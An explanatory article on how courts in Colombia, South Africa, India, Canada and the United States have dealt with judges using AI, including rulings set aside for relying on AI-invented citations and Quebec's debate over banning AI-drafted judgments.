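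Colombia's Constitutional Court examined Judge Padilla's judgment in ruling T-323 of 2024. It found no violation of the right to a fair procedure, because he had based his decision on legislation and case law before turning to ChatGPT. The court did not ban such tools, but it held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning and that judges should be open about using it and verify its answers. It also told the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines.

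In this ruling, the court applied the procedural test and gave great weight to the order of events. But it inferred that order largely from the judgment, and a judge who asked ChatGPT first could still place its answers after his own analysis. Without a time-stamped record, an appeal court can't easily tell which came first.

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in South Africa's High Court, the judge had disclosed nothing. A father wanted to move two children out of their private school. The acting judge ruled against him and later ordered that the ruling take effect while the father appealed. The second judgment contained a dozen faulty references, including wrong citations or quotations, and repeatedly cited *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, a case that doesn't exist.

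Two of the three appeal judges thought the order correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Justice Opperman, considered AI the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe reference but made no finding. She thought it improper to ask the acting judge about it privately. She wrote that if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court had been violated. Instead she decided the question again using real cases and reached the same result. The children stayed at their school, and she referred the acting judge to the body that disciplines lawyers.

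Her approach gives the losing party a proper decision even when nobody can prove who or what made the original one. But it is hard to use in sentencing appeals if the appeal court may interfere only when a sentence is clearly wrong. If a program raised a sentence from 24 months to 30, and the court upholds it because 30 months is within the normal range, the program's effect remains.

India's Supreme Court was stricter about invented cases four weeks earlier. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), a company tribunal had cited six precedents. Three of the citations led to no case, and the other three were to real judgments that didn't contain the passages the tribunal attributed to them. The justices declared that a ruling based on such material "is no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the material didn't affect the outcome. They cancelled the tribunal's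 order and the appeal ruling that upheld it.

Under this rule, the losing side doesn't have to prove what the judge was thinking. But the rule can also harm people who did nothing wrong. The bank said its lawyers had not cited the false cases, yet it lost an order it had obtained almost two years earlier. The tribunal had to start again, and the justices asked it to finish within two weeks if possible. The rule also doesn't help a defendant whose judge signed a draft without reading it, if the draft's citations were accurate.

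Courts disagree on whether citing false cases should invalidate a ruling. In another Indian dispute, the Andhra Pradesh High Court found that a trial judge had relied on AI-generated precedents, warned against the practice, and then upheld the ruling on its merits, the Lokmat Times reports. India's Supreme Court took up the issue in response. The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports that a Quebec judge annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because its precedents did not exist. The judge held that the arbitrator could not delegate his decision to anyone, let alone a language model. Lee expects that a judgment written with AI would also fail Canada's test for copied reasons. Many such judgments could still survive, because the losing side rarely has the evidence to overcome the test's presumption in the judge's favour.

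T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself in a Nevada family court, sued Judge Mari Parlade for money in federal court. Five of his motions had been rejected as frivolous because they lacked a required heading. Phillips said they had the heading, but not in capital letters, and concluded that Parlade had relied entirely on AI. A hurried human could have made the same mistake. Yona reports in *No Can Sue* that the federal court never examined whether Parlade had used AI.

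The court dismissed Phillips's lawsuit in August 2026 because American judges are immune from damages for judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that letting a machine decide is not a judicial act. But the court considered the kind of act, not how the judge performed it, and issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made by AI*, adds that nothing in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI.

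Judicial immunity protects a judge from paying damages, but a litigant who believes that a machine decided the case can still appeal or ask a higher court for an order correcting the lower one. If he could prove his claim, the higher court could cancel the ruling. Disciplinary bodies can also act against the judge. Phillips therefore lost only a claim for compensation, and the federal court did not endorse judges delegating their decisions to AI.

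### The argument over strict bans

Supporters of strict bans can point to much of the experimental evidence. People find it hard to ignore a number or a verdict once they have seen it, and warnings haven't reliably helped. A ban on asking AI for outcomes or reasons is meant to prevent the exposure instead of correcting for it afterwards. It is also easy to understand. Because a judge in Quebec shouldn't have an AI draft at all, she doesn't have to estimate how much one has influenced her.

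The main difficulty is enforcement. According to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), several of the court's judges were already using AI privately, without supervision, in 2024. The court responded by giving 22 volunteers a set of approved assistants for 98 days. Judges could use them to revise text, translate and look up statutes, but not to draft judgments or interpret the law. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 84% felt they had kept their professional autonomy, and none reported that AI had influenced a decision.

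Those answers are encouraging, but they come from volunteers describing their own thinking. The court can't compare them with what the judges typed, because it made the conversations inaccessible to its own leadership and the justice ministry. That choice protects judicial independence, but it also means nobody in charge could see whether a judge had asked the official software for a ruling. A judge using a chatbot on her own phone is even harder to supervise.

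A ban can reduce the number of judges who use AI while making the remaining use harder to study. Suppose 30 of 100 judges would ask a permitted program for drafts. The court could log their requests and check a sample. If a ban persuades 20 of them to stop, the other ten may turn to private chatbots, which leave the court no record. Most litigants would be better off, but those who appear before the ten could be worse off than under supervised use. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how many judges obey it, and no court has published that figure.

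Opponents also argue that slow courts cause injustice too. A man held in custody for a year before an acquittal has suffered a serious harm, even if the judge wrote every word herself. Small gains in speed can determine whether a backlog grows or shrinks. If a court receives 1,000 cases a month and resolves 960, its backlog grows by 40 a month. If software raised its output by 6.3%, the doubtful estimate from Pakistan, it would resolve about 1,020 and the backlog would shrink by about 20 a month.

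But a ban on using AI to decide cases need not give up all of that gain. Quebec still permits AI for chronologies, translations and searches within a document, tasks that take up judges' time everywhere. The main loss is in drafting, where Shenzhen claims its largest savings and a judge gives up the most control. Lee thinks the Quebec courts were right to draw the line early, but calls the guidelines "a professional restraint applied to a workload problem" that governments created by failing to fund the courts. Hiring more judges would address that problem without the risk, but would cost more.

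Quebec's chief judges expect to revise their guidelines as courts obtain their own secure tools, and the Superior Court wants to make its most-used assistants permanent. The Superior Court will then have to decide whether to keep judges' conversations with them completely private. It could let an independent researcher count how often judges ask for an outcome, without identifying the judges or cases.
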